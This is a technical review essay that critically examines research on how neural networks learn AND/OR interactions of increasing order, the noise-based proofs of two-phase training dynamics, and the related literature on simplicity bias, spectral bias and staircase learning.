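One reason for doubt is that the proof treats the noise in different interactions as independent, which it can't be in the lemma's own setting because the effects share outputs. The output v(a) enters the effect of a with a plus sign and the effect of the pair with a minus sign, and v(none) enters them with a minus and a plus. An error in either output therefore pushes the two effects in opposite directions, and their noise has a correlation of about −0.71. Keeping the doubled variances but including these correlations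 gives weights of 0.81 for each single variable and 0.89 for the pair at σ² = 0.1, and 0.56 and 0.46 at σ² = 1. Simple interactions still have an advantage under strong noise, though a much smaller one than in the table, but they have none at moderate noise.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues make a second, more important simplification by giving all triggers of the same order the same noise variance. The lemma describes noise in an interaction's effect, but the regression requires noise in its trigger. The effect is the trigger times the weight $w_T$, so noise with variance $2^k\sigma^2$ in the effect corresponds to a variance of $2^k\sigma^2/w_T^2$ in the trigger, but they leave out the $w_T^2$.

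The penalty depends on dropping the $w_T^2$. If it stays in, it cancels when the trigger is multiplied by its weight. The noise then adds the same amount to the expected error whatever the weights are, so the best weights are w\* at every noise level and there would be no second phase to explain. The lemma starts with noise in the outcome, which in any regression leaves the coefficients right on average. The theorem needs noise in the predictors, which pulls the coefficients towards zero.

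The argument could still be right if real triggers have an error that grows in proportion to the interaction's weight, as the theorem requires. That assumption needs a different justification, and two earlier papers from the group come closer to providing one.

### Noise in the inputs

In *Towards the Difficulty for a Deep Neural Network to Learn Concepts* (2023), Liu, Deng and colleagues add the noise to the input itself. They see it as a rough stand-in for the variation in real data, such as objects that are rotated or slightly deformed. Suppose that masking moves each variable by a distance τ, and that each variable also has a random error $\epsilon_i$ with variance σ². In the simplest case, the trigger of a set S becomes

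$$\prod_{i \in S}\left(1 + \frac{\epsilon_i}{\tau}\right), \quad\text{with variance}\quad \left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\right)^{|S|} - 1 .$$

An AND behaves like a product, and a product of many slightly wrong factors is less reliable than a product of a few. In this version, the noise is in the trigger and doesn't depend on the weight, so the cancellation doesn't occur.

The variance roughly doubles with each added variable only when the noise is as large as the masking distance. With σ = τ, the variance for k variables is $2^k - 1$, close to what the later proof assumes. With σ equal to a tenth of τ, it is 0.01 for one variable and about 0.10 for ten. The variance for ten variables is about ten times that for one, whereas the doubling rule makes it 512 times as large. Small errors in the input would still favour simple interactions, but much less strongly.

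The formula also covers only the simplest term in a Taylor expansion, which expresses the network's output as a sum of products of powers of its inputs. A real effect is a weighted sum of many such terms. Liu and colleagues describe the weights as "usually chaotic" and conclude that the variance of the whole effect "roughly" grows exponentially with order. This step is a judgement about typical networks, and they tested it experimentally.

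The researchers trained eight networks, six on images (AlexNet, VGG-11 and two ResNets, on CIFAR-10 or Tiny-ImageNet) and two on tabular data. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the training inputs and measured how much the interactions changed. In all eight networks, the variance rose roughly exponentially with order. The average size of the effects relative to their noise also fell as order increased. This is the best evidence in these papers that complex interactions are more fragile, and it includes residual networks, which the two-phase experiments left out.

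But these are averages over all the sets at each order, and most sets have effects close to zero. A low ratio of effect to noise at high orders may mean that strong complex interactions are unstable, or that there are hardly any strong ones and the average is mostly noise. The penalty in the regression requires the first explanation to be true. Testing this would require comparing salient interactions of similar strength at different orders.

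Liu and colleagues also point out that difficulty in this sense differs from difficulty for people. A person recognizes a large ball as easily as a small one. But a network that must check whether every pixel inside the ball has the same colour needs an interaction among many more pixels for the large ball, so their theory predicts that the large ball is harder to learn.

### Noise in the weights

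The expected error in the regression has a direct counterpart in the training of a Bayesian neural network. Such a network has a probability distribution for each parameter, and its training loss is an average over random draws from these distributions. It also makes a prediction by drawing several sets of parameters and averaging the results. Ordinary training has no direct counterpart to the expected error, because the network has a single value for each parameter at any moment and standard training doesn't average the loss over random versions of those values.

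Ren, Deng and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts* that Bayesian networks learn fewer complex interactions than ordinary ones. They consider only mean-field networks, in which each parameter has its own independent normal distribution. They first replace the random parameters with fixed ones and add noise to the input and the lower layers instead. They then show that high-order interactions are more sensitive to this noise, and finally that this sensitivity makes them harder to learn.

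The evidence for the replacement in the first step is empirical. The added noise was fitted layer by layer so that the features of the substitute network matched those of the Bayesian one. The mismatch in the last layer was then measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It was between 0.06 and 0.16 on four networks, compared with 4.5 to 21.4 for a baseline that used one mean and one variance for all the features. This baseline is easy to beat because it ignores every difference between features, but the substitute's mismatch is also low in absolute terms. The networks were small (fully connected ones with five to eight layers, and a LeNet for CIFAR-10), so it is an open question how well the substitute would work for a large model.

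In their experiments, high-order interactions were weaker in the Bayesian networks than in the ordinary ones, as predicted. This is the closest thing to a direct test of the idea that noise during training discourages complex interactions, because here the researchers know that the noise is present. But the two kinds of network differ in more than noise. The training loss of a Bayesian network also has a term that pulls the distribution of each parameter towards a standard normal distribution, which is centred on zero, and this pull might itself weaken complex interactions. A network with the same pull but no random draws would be a useful control.

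Ren, Deng and colleagues allow that Bayesian networks can learn complex interactions. The network also learns the amount of noise, so if a task requires complex interactions, training can reduce the uncertainty of the parameters until those interactions become learnable. One can read a Bayesian network's noise level directly from its learned distributions, but an ordinary network has no such quantity, which is a problem for the 2024 proof.

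### What the proof predicts and what it takes from the data

Because no one can measure σ² in an ordinary network, Ren, Zhang and colleagues fit it. They take the salient interactions of the finished network as w\*, compute the predicted strength at each order for different noise levels, and choose for each epoch the level whose predictions best match the measured distribution. They acknowledge that they don't know how σ² changes during training, except that it probably doesn't fall linearly.

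They defend the simplifications by pointing to how well the predictions fit. For image, language and 3D-shape networks, a series of falling noise levels produced distributions that closely match the measured ones throughout the second phase. This fit deserves some weight because only one number, σ², can be adjusted for each epoch, and it has to reproduce the relative strength of ten orders. If a network had learned its middle orders before its low ones, probably no value of σ² would give a good match.

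The fit is weaker evidence than a true forecast would be, because the theory starts from the finished network's weights. With σ² = 0 the predicted weights equal those weights by construction, and with large σ² low orders dominate. Any formula that moves smoothly between these two extremes might fit about as well. For example, one could multiply the final strength at order k by $r^k$ and let r rise from near 0 to 1. If that worked equally well, the theory's match would confirm that networks learn simple interactions before complex ones, which the measurements already show, but not that noise is the cause. A stronger test would estimate the noise at each epoch from something other than the interactions, such as how much the outputs vary between training runs, and then use that estimate to predict the distribution.

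The proof also leaves out much of what happens in training, including the learning rate, batches of examples and gradient descent. The architecture matters only through the finished weights. Ren, Zhang and colleagues present this as a strength, since they want to explain what different networks have in common. But as a result, the proof shows what the best weights would be for each noise level without showing that gradient descent will visit them in turn.

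The proof also leaves out the distribution of the data. The regression is on masked versions of a single input, and its target is what the network finally learns, not the correct answer. Ren, Zhang and colleagues note that this target probably includes overfitted interactions. The proof therefore covers the order in which a network learns its interactions, not whether they generalize.

Suppose instead that the finished network in the two-variable case has only the pair interaction, with an effect of 1. At σ² = 0.1 the formula gives the pair a weight of 0.23 and each single variable a weight of 0.21. The network would appear to have learned two simple interactions, but these only approximate the complex one and vanish as the noise goes to zero. If the pair were a memorized quirk of one training example, the simple interactions would approximate that quirk. So under this theory, an interaction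 can be simple and appear early without holding for new data.

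## The evidence that complex interactions generalize worse

Researchers can find out which interactions hold for new data only by comparing a network's interactions on its training data with those on data it hasn't seen. The group makes this comparison in some of its tests. In others, it adds noise or wrong labels and assumes that any interactions that appear as a result wouldn't generalize. Both kinds of test link high order to poor generalization, but the second kind depends on that assumption being correct.

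### Comparing averages on training and test data

In *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues call an interaction generalizable if it appears often on both training and test inputs. For example, if a face detector combines eyes, nose and mouth in many training photographs, it should combine them in new photographs too. The researchers give a single score to all the interactions of one order within a category, such as all pairs of patches in images of the digit 7, rather than scoring each interaction separately.

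To compute the score, they average the effect of each set of variables over the training inputs in the category and do the same for the test inputs. They then compare the two lists of averages with the Jaccard similarity,

$$\text{Sim} = \frac{\sum_i \min(a_i, b_i)}{\sum_i \max(a_i, b_i)},$$

where $a_i$ comes from the training data and $b_i$ from the test data. The entries can't be negative, so each set has two of them, one for a positive average and one for the size of a negative average. The score is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common.

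The averages in the following table are invented.

| Set | Training average | Test average | Added to the top sum | Added to the bottom sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| c | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| a, b | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| a, c | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| b, c | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The score is 1.7/2.0 = 0.85 for order 1 and 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38, for order 2. The pair ac lowers the order 2 score the most for its size because its effect changes sign between training and test data, so it adds nothing to the numerator while both of its averages count in the denominator.

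Zhou and colleagues computed these scores for five networks. Two were seven-layer fully connected networks, one trained on census records and the other on data about TV news. The other three were AlexNet, VGG-11 and ResNet-20, all trained on MNIST. Scores were usually higher for low orders than for high orders. Later papers from the group also found that similarity falls as order rises. Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores over ten categories, as did Cheng and colleagues, who tested LeNet, AlexNet and two sizes of VGG. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* added BERT-Tiny, trained on the SST-2 sentences. The fall in similarity is therefore the group's best-replicated result on generalization, although every replication uses the same measure.

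The measure best suits data in which a variable means the same thing in every input, such as census records, where one variable might be a person's age. In images, however, a variable is a position, so the average effect of two patches mixes pictures in which they show a wing with pictures in which they show sky. Centring the digits in MNIST reduces this mixing, but birds vary in pose even after cropping. In text, the third word sampled from one sentence has no particular connection to the third word sampled from another. The mixing could hurt complex interactions more than simple ones, since more patches have to line up, so it may account for part of the fall.

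Averaging also makes interactions that are strong on very few inputs look weak. If an interaction has an effect of 5 on one training image in a hundred and none on the others, its average is 0.05. The score is therefore a poor measure of the interactions that a network uses to memorize single examples, which are the ones most relevant to overfitting.

### Wrong labels and perturbed inputs

Wrong labels make memorization easier to study. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet, ResNet-20 and VGG-11 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels wrong. Networks trained on more wrong labels usually had stronger high-order interactions on the training examples. This connects complex interactions to memorization, but it doesn't show whether the stronger interactions occur only on the mislabelled examples or on all of them.

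Zhang and colleagues changed only 0.17% of the labels and found higher-order interactions on the mislabelled examples themselves. The confusing-samples paper describes a similar experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10. To make some images hard for the network, the researchers took three images from each of nine classes and gave all 27 the label of the remaining class. They defined hard images as those with the highest average loss during training. These images tended to have many high-order interactions whose positive and negative effects largely cancelled out, while the easy ones usually had only low-order interactions.

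Memorizing an image should take a complex interaction. A network that has to label one picture of a cat differently from all the others needs a pattern that only this picture matches, and a pattern with many parts is less likely to occur elsewhere. But a complex interaction isn't necessarily a sign of memorization. Some birds may be recognizable only by a combination of five markings, and an interaction among those markings would be both complex and useful on new photographs. Tests with wrong labels contain no patterns of this kind, so they can't be used to measure how common such patterns are.

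Zhou and colleagues also report that networks trained on fewer wrong labels learn simple interactions faster. They measured speed by how soon a network's single-variable effects came to resemble those it had at the end of training. This comparison is harder to interpret because the networks have different end points. A network trained on 30% wrong labels reaches its final state only after memorizing thousands of them, so one would expect its interactions of any order to approach their final values more slowly.

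In another test, they used adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to mislead the network. They measured what proportion of the salient interactions on the original input changed sign on the perturbed one. This proportion rose with order in AlexNet and VGG-11, both trained on CIFAR-10, and in the two fully connected networks. They argue that this fragility explains why complex interactions generalize worse, since the differences between training and test inputs act as a kind of noise. The result supports their explanation by showing that complex interactions are fragile. Ordinary differences between images may also break these interactions, but the test doesn't show this because it used only adversarial perturbations.

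### Learning a complex interaction by a detour

Zhou and colleagues also studied how a network learns a complex interaction when it is the only thing to learn. The inputs were all 1,024 strings of ten zeros and ones. The target was the AND of m of the ten variables, which is 1 if all m are 1 and 0 otherwise. A five-layer fully connected network learned a low-order AND directly. When the AND had a high order, the network took what Zhou and colleagues call a detour. It first learned low-order interactions, then moved to higher orders, and only later removed the low-order interactions it had learned by mistake.

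A detour is what one would expect from a network that learns simple interactions first. Single-variable effects give a partial fit to any AND in this task. If the network uses only those effects, the best it can do is to explain a share

$$\frac{m}{2^m - 1}$$

of the variance in the target. This is two thirds when m is 2 and about 16% when m is 5. The simple effects are therefore worth having for a while, but they get in the way once the network has learned the real pattern. The two-variable regression with a pure pair interaction behaved in the same way.

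Zhou and colleagues conclude from the detour that complex interactions are less likely to generalize. The experiment can't support this, because the network trained on every possible input, leaving no new data to generalize to. It does show that a complex interaction is hard to learn. It also weakens the case for using order as a sign of reliability, because the mistaken interactions during the detour are the simple ones. A network that stopped training at that point would have a low average order and the wrong answer.

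### Decay-shaped and spindle-shaped distributions

The Jaccard scores compare one order with another, but Cheng and colleagues go further and hypothesize that a network's interactions divide into two groups, generalizable and non-generalizable, with different distributions across orders. Under their hypothesis, the strength of generalizable interactions is largest at low orders and falls as order rises, which they call a decay-shaped distribution. The strength of non-generalizable interactions is concentrated at middle orders, as in an untrained network, which gives a spindle-shaped distribution. On this view, an overfitted network has these middle-order interactions in addition to the generalizable ones.

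Cheng and colleagues first looked for these shapes during training. At the point where the loss gap began to grow, networks trained on CIFAR-10, CUB-200-2011, Tiny-ImageNet and SST-2 had decay-shaped distributions. When they trained the networks further and subtracted the earlier strength at each order from the later strength, the difference was spindle-shaped. BERT-Medium was a partial exception because it started with very simple interactions, so its distribution was not spindle-shaped early in training. They suggest that it had already learned these interactions during pretraining on a large body of text.

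Their rescaling of the effects helps produce the spindle. Before comparing different points in training, they divided all effects by the average total strength at order 1. The total at order 1 therefore equals 1 at every point, and the difference between points at that order will be close to zero unless the balance of positive and negative effects shifts. A network could learn many new single-variable effects while overfitting, and the plot would hardly show them. The drop from the middle orders to the highest ones is still informative, but the drop towards order 1 is partly a result of the rescaling.

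They also don't check whether the interactions added after the gap opens fail on test data. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, test accuracy was still rising during that phase, so some of what a network learns then probably generalizes. If so, the spindle contains both useful and useless interactions.

#### Adding noise on purpose

In two further experiments, Cheng and colleagues tried to add non-generalizable patterns directly to ResNet-20, VGG-11 and VGG-16 networks trained on image datasets. In the first, they added random noise to a network's parameters and recorded how much each interaction changed. In the second, they added an adversarial perturbation to the input instead. In both, the strength of the changes was spindle-shaped, and the spindle grew with the strength of the noise or perturbation.

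These results are a useful check on what noise looks like in a trained network. Zhang and colleagues had derived the spindle for random effects, and here it appears in networks whose parameters are no longer random. But neither experiment involves overfitting. Cheng and colleagues connect noise with overfitting by arguing that an overfitted pattern helps on very few training examples and acts like random noise on the rest. This is plausible for a pattern that memorizes one image, but less plausible for one that many training images share by coincidence. For example, a watermark on most pictures of one class can be a simple, strong and stable cue in training but useless elsewhere.

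#### Fitting the two shapes

Cheng and colleagues also propose a method for splitting the interactions of a trained network into the two distributions. They describe the spindle at order m with the formula

$$\beta\,\frac{\Gamma(\alpha n+1)}{\Gamma(m+1)\,\Gamma(\alpha n-m+1)},$$

where β sets its height and α its width. The gamma function Γ extends factorials to fractions, so when αn is a whole number, the formula is β times the number of ways to choose m variables out of αn. For the decay, they use the predictions of the noise regression in the 2024 proof, with a noise level δ and a scale γ. They then choose all four parameters to match twenty measured numbers, the positive and the negative strength at each of ten orders.

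As researchers added more noise to the networks, the fitted spindle grew, the fitted decay changed little and the remaining error stayed small. The method can therefore recover a known disturbance. In ordinary training, the fitted spindle shrank before the loss gap opened and grew again afterwards.

It is less clear that the fit separates the two groups in an ordinary network, because both formulas are flexible. With ten variables, the spindle peaks at order 5 when α = 1 and at order 3 when α = 0.6. When α = 0.2, it becomes a decay, with values of 2β at order 1, β at order 2 and nothing at higher orders. The decay formula can also produce a hump, because at δ = 0 it returns the interactions of the fully trained network, whatever their distribution. Setting δ = 0 and γ = 1 with no spindle would therefore fit that network perfectly and classify everything it has learned as generalizable. Cheng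 and colleagues say that a large enough δ removes the high-order interactions that cancel out, but they give an upper limit (δ ≤ 0.001), which allows zero.

The researchers acknowledge that the split describes only a general trend. Some interactions in the decay may not generalize, and some in the spindle may. The method can't distinguish them because it fits the total strength at each order, not individual interactions. If the fitted decay at order 2 is 9 and the fitted spindle is 1, the method assigns 90% of the strength at that order to the generalizable group, but it can't identify which pairs belong there.

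The shape of the decay may depend on how interactions are measured. Zhou and colleagues counted salient AND interactions in networks trained without added label noise and found more at middle orders than at low or high orders. Cheng and colleagues summed the strength of interactions instead and included OR interactions. The two findings don't contradict each other, because a few strong simple interactions can outweigh many weak complex ones, and a single OR interaction can replace a large number of AND interactions. But they mean that a peak at middle orders isn't enough to show that a network has overfitted.

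### Complex interactions on a few inputs

All these distributions are averages over inputs, but when a network begins to overfit, complex interactions emerge on only some inputs. The confusing-samples paper calls these inputs confusing samples and reports that the effects of the complex interactions largely cancel out.

Confusing samples only partly overlap with hard ones. Some hard images have only a few interactions, too weak to give a confident answer, and these don't count as confusing. Some confusing images are easy, because although they have many complex interactions, they have enough simple ones favoring the right class to outweigh them, and the network can still classify the images correctly with high confidence.

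To compare networks, the researchers gave each image an average order,

$$\eta = \frac{\sum_k k\,J^{(k)}}{\sum_k J^{(k)}},$$

where $J^{(k)}$ is the total strength at order k. An image with strengths of 6, 3 and 1 at the first three orders has an average order of 1.5. They plotted each image's average order in one network against its average order in another. If the networks agreed on which images were confusing, the points would lie near the diagonal. For two networks with the same design but different random starting parameters, most points lay away from it. The researchers describe the two sets of confusing samples as completely different, although the networks had similar accuracy.

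They then looked for the cause of the difference by swapping parts of networks. They used ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, counting the first nine layers as low, and BERT-Tiny on SST-2, counting the first block as low. Pairs of networks given the low layers of the same trained network had similar confusing samples, even when their high layers differed. This was also true of ResNets with different designs above the low layers. When the low layers came from two different trained networks, the confusing samples differed. Two networks trained on separate sets of 1,000 images also had similar confusing samples if they shared just the first layer.

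These experiments show that complex interactions on an image aren't simply a sign that the image is unusual or difficult. The role of the low layers is less certain because the researchers masked patches of the low layers' output instead of the image itself. Two networks therefore had the same input variables only if they had the same low layers, and a difference in input variables alone could make their average orders differ. Masking the original image in every network would remove the problem.

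The results also come from networks trained adversarially, on deliberately perturbed images. Only the Jaccard scores and the distributions over time come from networks with ordinary training. Adversarial training is meant to make a network less sensitive to small changes, and high-order interactions are especially sensitive to them, so the proportion of confusing samples could well be different in ordinary networks.

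### Checking each interaction against a second network

The Jaccard similarity gives one score to all interactions of the same order, and the four-parameter fit splits only the total strength. To score single interactions, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, train a second network on the test set, give both networks the same input, and check whether the interaction appears in both. They point out that searching directly for the same interaction across many test inputs would take too much computation, especially for language.

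Let $I_S$ be the effect of a set S in the original network and $I'_S$ its effect in the second one. A salient interaction counts as generalizable if

$$|I'_S| > \tau \quad\text{and}\quad I_S \cdot I'_S > 0,$$

where τ is the salience threshold. The effect must be salient in both networks and have the same sign. This avoids the problem of matching positions across images, because the comparison is always on one image.

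He and colleagues use the measure to calculate the share of a network's salient interaction strength that generalizes, and they describe three phases of training, the first two of which match the phases described earlier. In the first phase, the network loses interactions that are mostly absent from the second network and gains simple ones that the second network tends to share, so the generalizable share rises. In the second phase, fewer of the new interactions generalize, and the training loss now falls faster than the test loss. In the third phase, the simple interactions have stopped changing and the network learns only complex ones, most of which don't generalize. The test loss levels off or rises.

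Adding a third phase to the two-phase account separates two situations that the loss gap does not distinguish. Suppose a network has a total interaction strength of 10, of which 8 generalizes. In the second phase, it might add another 10, of which 4 generalizes. The share that generalizes falls from 80% to 60%, but the network has still gained something that helps on new data. If none of the new strength generalizes, more training brings no benefit, and the network is overfitting in the everyday sense.

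The measure uses the second network as a substitute for the test data, and He and colleagues recognize part of the problem this creates. If they train several such networks, an interaction may appear in one but not the others, and they call it an open problem whether such an interaction is truly generalizable. They tried counting an interaction as generalizable if any of the second networks had it. Under this rule, adding networks can raise the count but never lower it, so the count depends on how many networks one trains.

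The findings on confusing samples suggest a more serious problem. If two networks with different starting parameters have complex interactions on different images even when trained on the same data, a complex interaction can be missing from the second network because it started from different parameters. The second network is also trained on the test set, which is usually much smaller than the training set, so it has less chance to learn rare patterns. Both effects would make complex interactions look less generalizable than they are. Training a second network on the original training set would show how much two networks disagree when their data is the same.

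The paper is also unfinished. In the first version, from 13 May 2025, He and colleagues say the earlier support for the claim about complex interactions lacked rigour, even though three of them, including Quanshi Zhang, had worked on that evidence. They call their own support empirical and say the reason for the three phases remains unproven. The draft still has placeholders such as "Appendix xx". They say they haven't evaluated models with more than 1 billion parameters, but for their last experiment, which removes non-generalizable interactions from the output, they list models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion.

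In a later version, dated 21 May, the group kept the definition of the measure and the claim of three phases but dropped the experiments. The group says this version exists only so that others can cite it. The three phases are best treated as a hypothesis until the group publishes the experiments in a finished form. The measure still improves on the Jaccard similarity, because it can identify a complex interaction that generalizes or a simple one that doesn't.

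## The view that networks learn simple functions first, whatever the measure

In the second phase of the group's account, a network learns simple interactions before complex ones. Other researchers have reported the same progression with different measures of simplicity, and some have proved that it occurs in small networks. They use the term "simplicity bias" for the tendency of trained networks to find simple functions or to learn them first. If they are right, an interaction's order may be just another measure of simplicity. Networks would then generalize because they learn simple functions first and simple functions often fit natural data.

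### Linear functions and low frequencies

The idea is older than the group's two-phase papers. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) list *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, by Arpit and colleagues (2017), among the evidence for it. According to a summary in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Kalimeris and colleagues found in 2019 that a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted inputs, explains a network's predictions well early in training. The network learns more complex functions later. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) adds that the network keeps this linear part until the end of training.

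Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, measured simplicity by frequency. Fourier analysis expresses a function as a sum of waves, and low-frequency waves change slowly as the input changes. They found that networks learn the low frequencies first, a tendency they named spectral bias and Zhi-Qin John Xu's group calls the frequency principle. They also found that random changes to a trained network's parameters disturb its low frequencies least, much as noise disturbs low-order interactions least in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) distinguishes spectral bias from the related idea of simplicity bias, because spectral bias concerns only the course of training.

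Spectral bias depends on the design of the network. Most networks apply a function called ReLU inside each artificial neuron. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) predicted that the bias would disappear if ReLU were replaced with a function called Hat, and confirmed this in experiments. If the order of an interaction behaves like frequency, the regression argument of Ren, Zhang and colleagues is incomplete, because it accounts for the architecture only through the trained weights. Training the same networks with Hat would be an easy way to check this.

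There are proofs of simplicity bias for small networks. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) proves that when a linear classifier can separate the data, a network with one hidden layer depends mainly on the one direction that separates the classes, no matter how many complex features could also separate them. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves a version for data that no linear classifier can separate, and finds that the bias can become extreme as the training loss nears zero. In that setting, long training makes a network rely on fewer features, whereas in the group's second phase it makes interactions more complex.

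### Staircases and leaps

The most precise results are about inputs made of bits. Suppose an input has d bits, each written as −1 or +1, and the right answer depends on only a few of them. Any function of the bits is a weighted sum of products such as $z_1$ or $z_1z_2z_3$. These products are the function's Fourier terms, and the number of bits in a product is its degree. Each product is also called a parity because it is −1 when an odd number of its bits are −1 and +1 otherwise.

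Two functions of the same four bits can both have degree 4 and still differ greatly in difficulty:

$$z_1z_2z_3z_4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4 .$$

At the start of training, the gradient's correlation with the bits of a degree-k term is about $d^{-(k-1)/2}$. With $d = 100$ input bits, this is about 0.001 for the lone degree-4 term, so the network has almost no signal to follow. The second function, called a staircase, also contains $z_1$, whose correlation doesn't shrink as d grows. Once the network has learned $z_1$, the term $z_1z_2$ makes the second bit easier to find, and each later term does the same for the next bit.

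In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) proved that a very wide two-layer network can learn a function of d input bits from a number of examples proportional to d only if the function's terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. This condition is also sufficient, except for exceptional choices of the weights on the terms.

The same researchers extended the idea to larger steps in *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023). If $S_1, \dots, S_m$ are the sets of bits in the function's terms, its leap is

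$$\text{Leap} = \min_{\text{orderings}}\; \max_i \;\bigl|\,S_i \setminus (S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_{i-1})\,\bigr| .$$

This is the largest number of new bits that the network has to find at once, if it takes the terms in the best sequence. The number of training steps should then grow as

$$d^{\,\max(\text{Leap}-1,\;1)},$$

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. With 100 input bits, this gives a million for the four-bit parity (leap 4), 10,000 for $z_1 + z_1z_2z_3z_4$ (leap 3) and 100 for the staircase (leap 1). In one experiment, they trained a network of 300 neurons on a sum of four terms, of degrees 1, 5, 9 and 14. The error stayed flat for a long time, fell sharply when the network found the next group of bits, and then levelled off again.

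The proof for larger leaps covers normally distributed inputs rather than bits, and it requires training the network's two layers one after the other, with limits on the size of the weights. For bits, the formula is a conjecture, supported by experiments and by a lower bound for algorithms that use only noisy averages of the data. Even so, this work comes closer than the regression argument to explaining why gradient descent learns simple parts first. It also implies that difficulty depends on more than complexity, since a degree-14 term can be easy to learn if the function has simpler terms leading up to it.

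Degree also affects which function a network learns when several fit the training data. If the second bit is +1 in every training example, $z_1$ and $z_1z_2$ fit equally well. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) summarizes an earlier proof by Abbe and colleagues that random feature models, in which only the last layer is trained, learn the lower-degree function in such cases. Experiments with transformers gave similar results.

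### Statistics of increasing complexity

All these measures describe the function a network computes. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) look at the data instead. The first-order statistics of a class of images are the average value of each pixel, the second-order ones describe how pairs of pixels vary together, and higher orders involve more pixels. Belrose and colleagues use a Taylor expansion of the loss around the average input to argue that high-order statistics should matter little at first and become important one order after another.

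To test this, they trained image networks on ordinary data and gave them artificial images at many points in training. Some were real photographs, altered as little as possible to match the statistics of another class. For example, a photograph of an airplane might be given the averages and pairwise relations of the bird class. A network that uses only these low-order statistics should classify it as a bird. By chance, 10% of the answers would match the new class. For a ConvNeXt network, over 40% matched after about 1,000 of 65,000 training steps, and the effect wore off later in training.

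Other test images were random but matched the low-order statistics of a class. Accuracy peaked earlier and at a lower level on images that matched only the first-order statistics than on images that also matched the second-order ones. On some datasets, networks early in training did better on images with independently drawn pixels than on real images. By the end of training, accuracy on the artificial images was often below chance. MNIST was an exception, probably because pixel averages and pairwise relations are enough to produce a recognizable digit.

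Belrose and colleagues repeated the test on Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They generated text by choosing each token based only on overall token frequencies or only on the previous token. The models' loss on this text fell until about step 64 to 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again, at least in the larger models. Belrose and colleagues attribute the second fall to in-context learning, in which a model picks up the pattern of a text while processing it. Their evidence is correlational. At about the same time in training, the models' loss starts to be lower on later tokens in a text than on earlier ones.

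Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, come closest to studying interactions. They made "clones" of a collection of children's stories, each of which keeps only dependencies among a limited number of tokens. They sampled each clone from a special transformer whose depth sets this limit (n layers allow dependencies among up to $2^{n-1}+1$ tokens). Two, four and six layers gave limits of 3, 9 and 33. They then trained an ordinary BERT-like model on the original stories and measured its loss on each clone. The loss hardly changed after 10,000 steps on the clone with a limit of 3, and stopped improving after about 30,000 on the clone with a limit of 9. On the clone with a limit of 33, it was still falling when training ended at 100,000 steps.

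This result agrees with the group's second phase but makes it harder to interpret that phase as the onset of overfitting. The clones came from stories outside the training set, so what the model learned late about large groups of tokens helped on new text. The clones may differ in more than the size of these groups, and Rende and colleagues can't rule out leftover correlations from the sampling. They also use "interactions" to mean dependencies in the text, whereas the group means effects on one network's output. Still, the result is evidence from natural data that complex patterns can be worth learning.

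*Position* (2026), which argues for more study of training dynamics, warns that spectral bias and the bias towards low-order statistics are not simple generalizations of each other. The same caution applies to treating a bias towards low-order interactions as a version of either one.

### The same function under different measures

The measures can disagree about which of two functions is simpler. To compare them, let $x_i = 1$ if bit i is present and 0 if it is masked, and write $z_i = 1 - 2x_i$. A parity of three bits is then

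$$z_1z_2z_3 = 1 - 2(x_1+x_2+x_3) + 4(x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3) - 8x_1x_2x_3 .$$

Three-bit parity, with outputs of ±1, is a single Fourier term, but it has seven AND interactions and a constant of 1. Three interactions are of order 1 with weight −2, three are of order 2 with weight 4, and one is of order 3 with weight −8, so the interaction strength is 6 at order 1, 12 at order 2 and 8 at order 3. A three-bit AND, by contrast, is a single interaction but has eight Fourier terms.

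Peters and colleagues use another measure, sensitivity, which is the number of bits in an input that would change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over inputs. Flipping any bit always changes the answer of a parity, but it changes the answer of an AND only when all the other bits are 1.

| Measure | Parity of three bits | AND of three bits |
|---|---|---|
| AND interactions, without the constant | 7, of orders 1 to 3 | 1, of order 3 |
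| Fourier terms | 1, of degree 3 | 8, of degrees 0 to 3 |
| Leap | 3 | 1 |
| Sensitivity | 3 | 0.75 |

Both functions have a highest order of 3, yet the AND has the lowest possible leap for three bits and the parity has the highest. The gap widens with more bits. An AND of ten bits has a sensitivity of about 0.02, because it is almost always 0, while a parity of ten bits has a sensitivity of 10. The AND's low leap also explains the detour that Zhou and colleagues found in networks learning a high-order AND. The simple effects that the network learned first are the lower steps of a staircase. A parity has no lower steps, so a network would have nothing useful to learn first.

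Adding OR interactions shrinks parity's description but doesn't make it simple. For three bits, the total absolute effect falls from 26 to 14 under the group's rule of minimizing that total. Order 3 always accounts for 8 of the 14. The other 6 can be at order 1, at order 2, or split between the two without changing the total.

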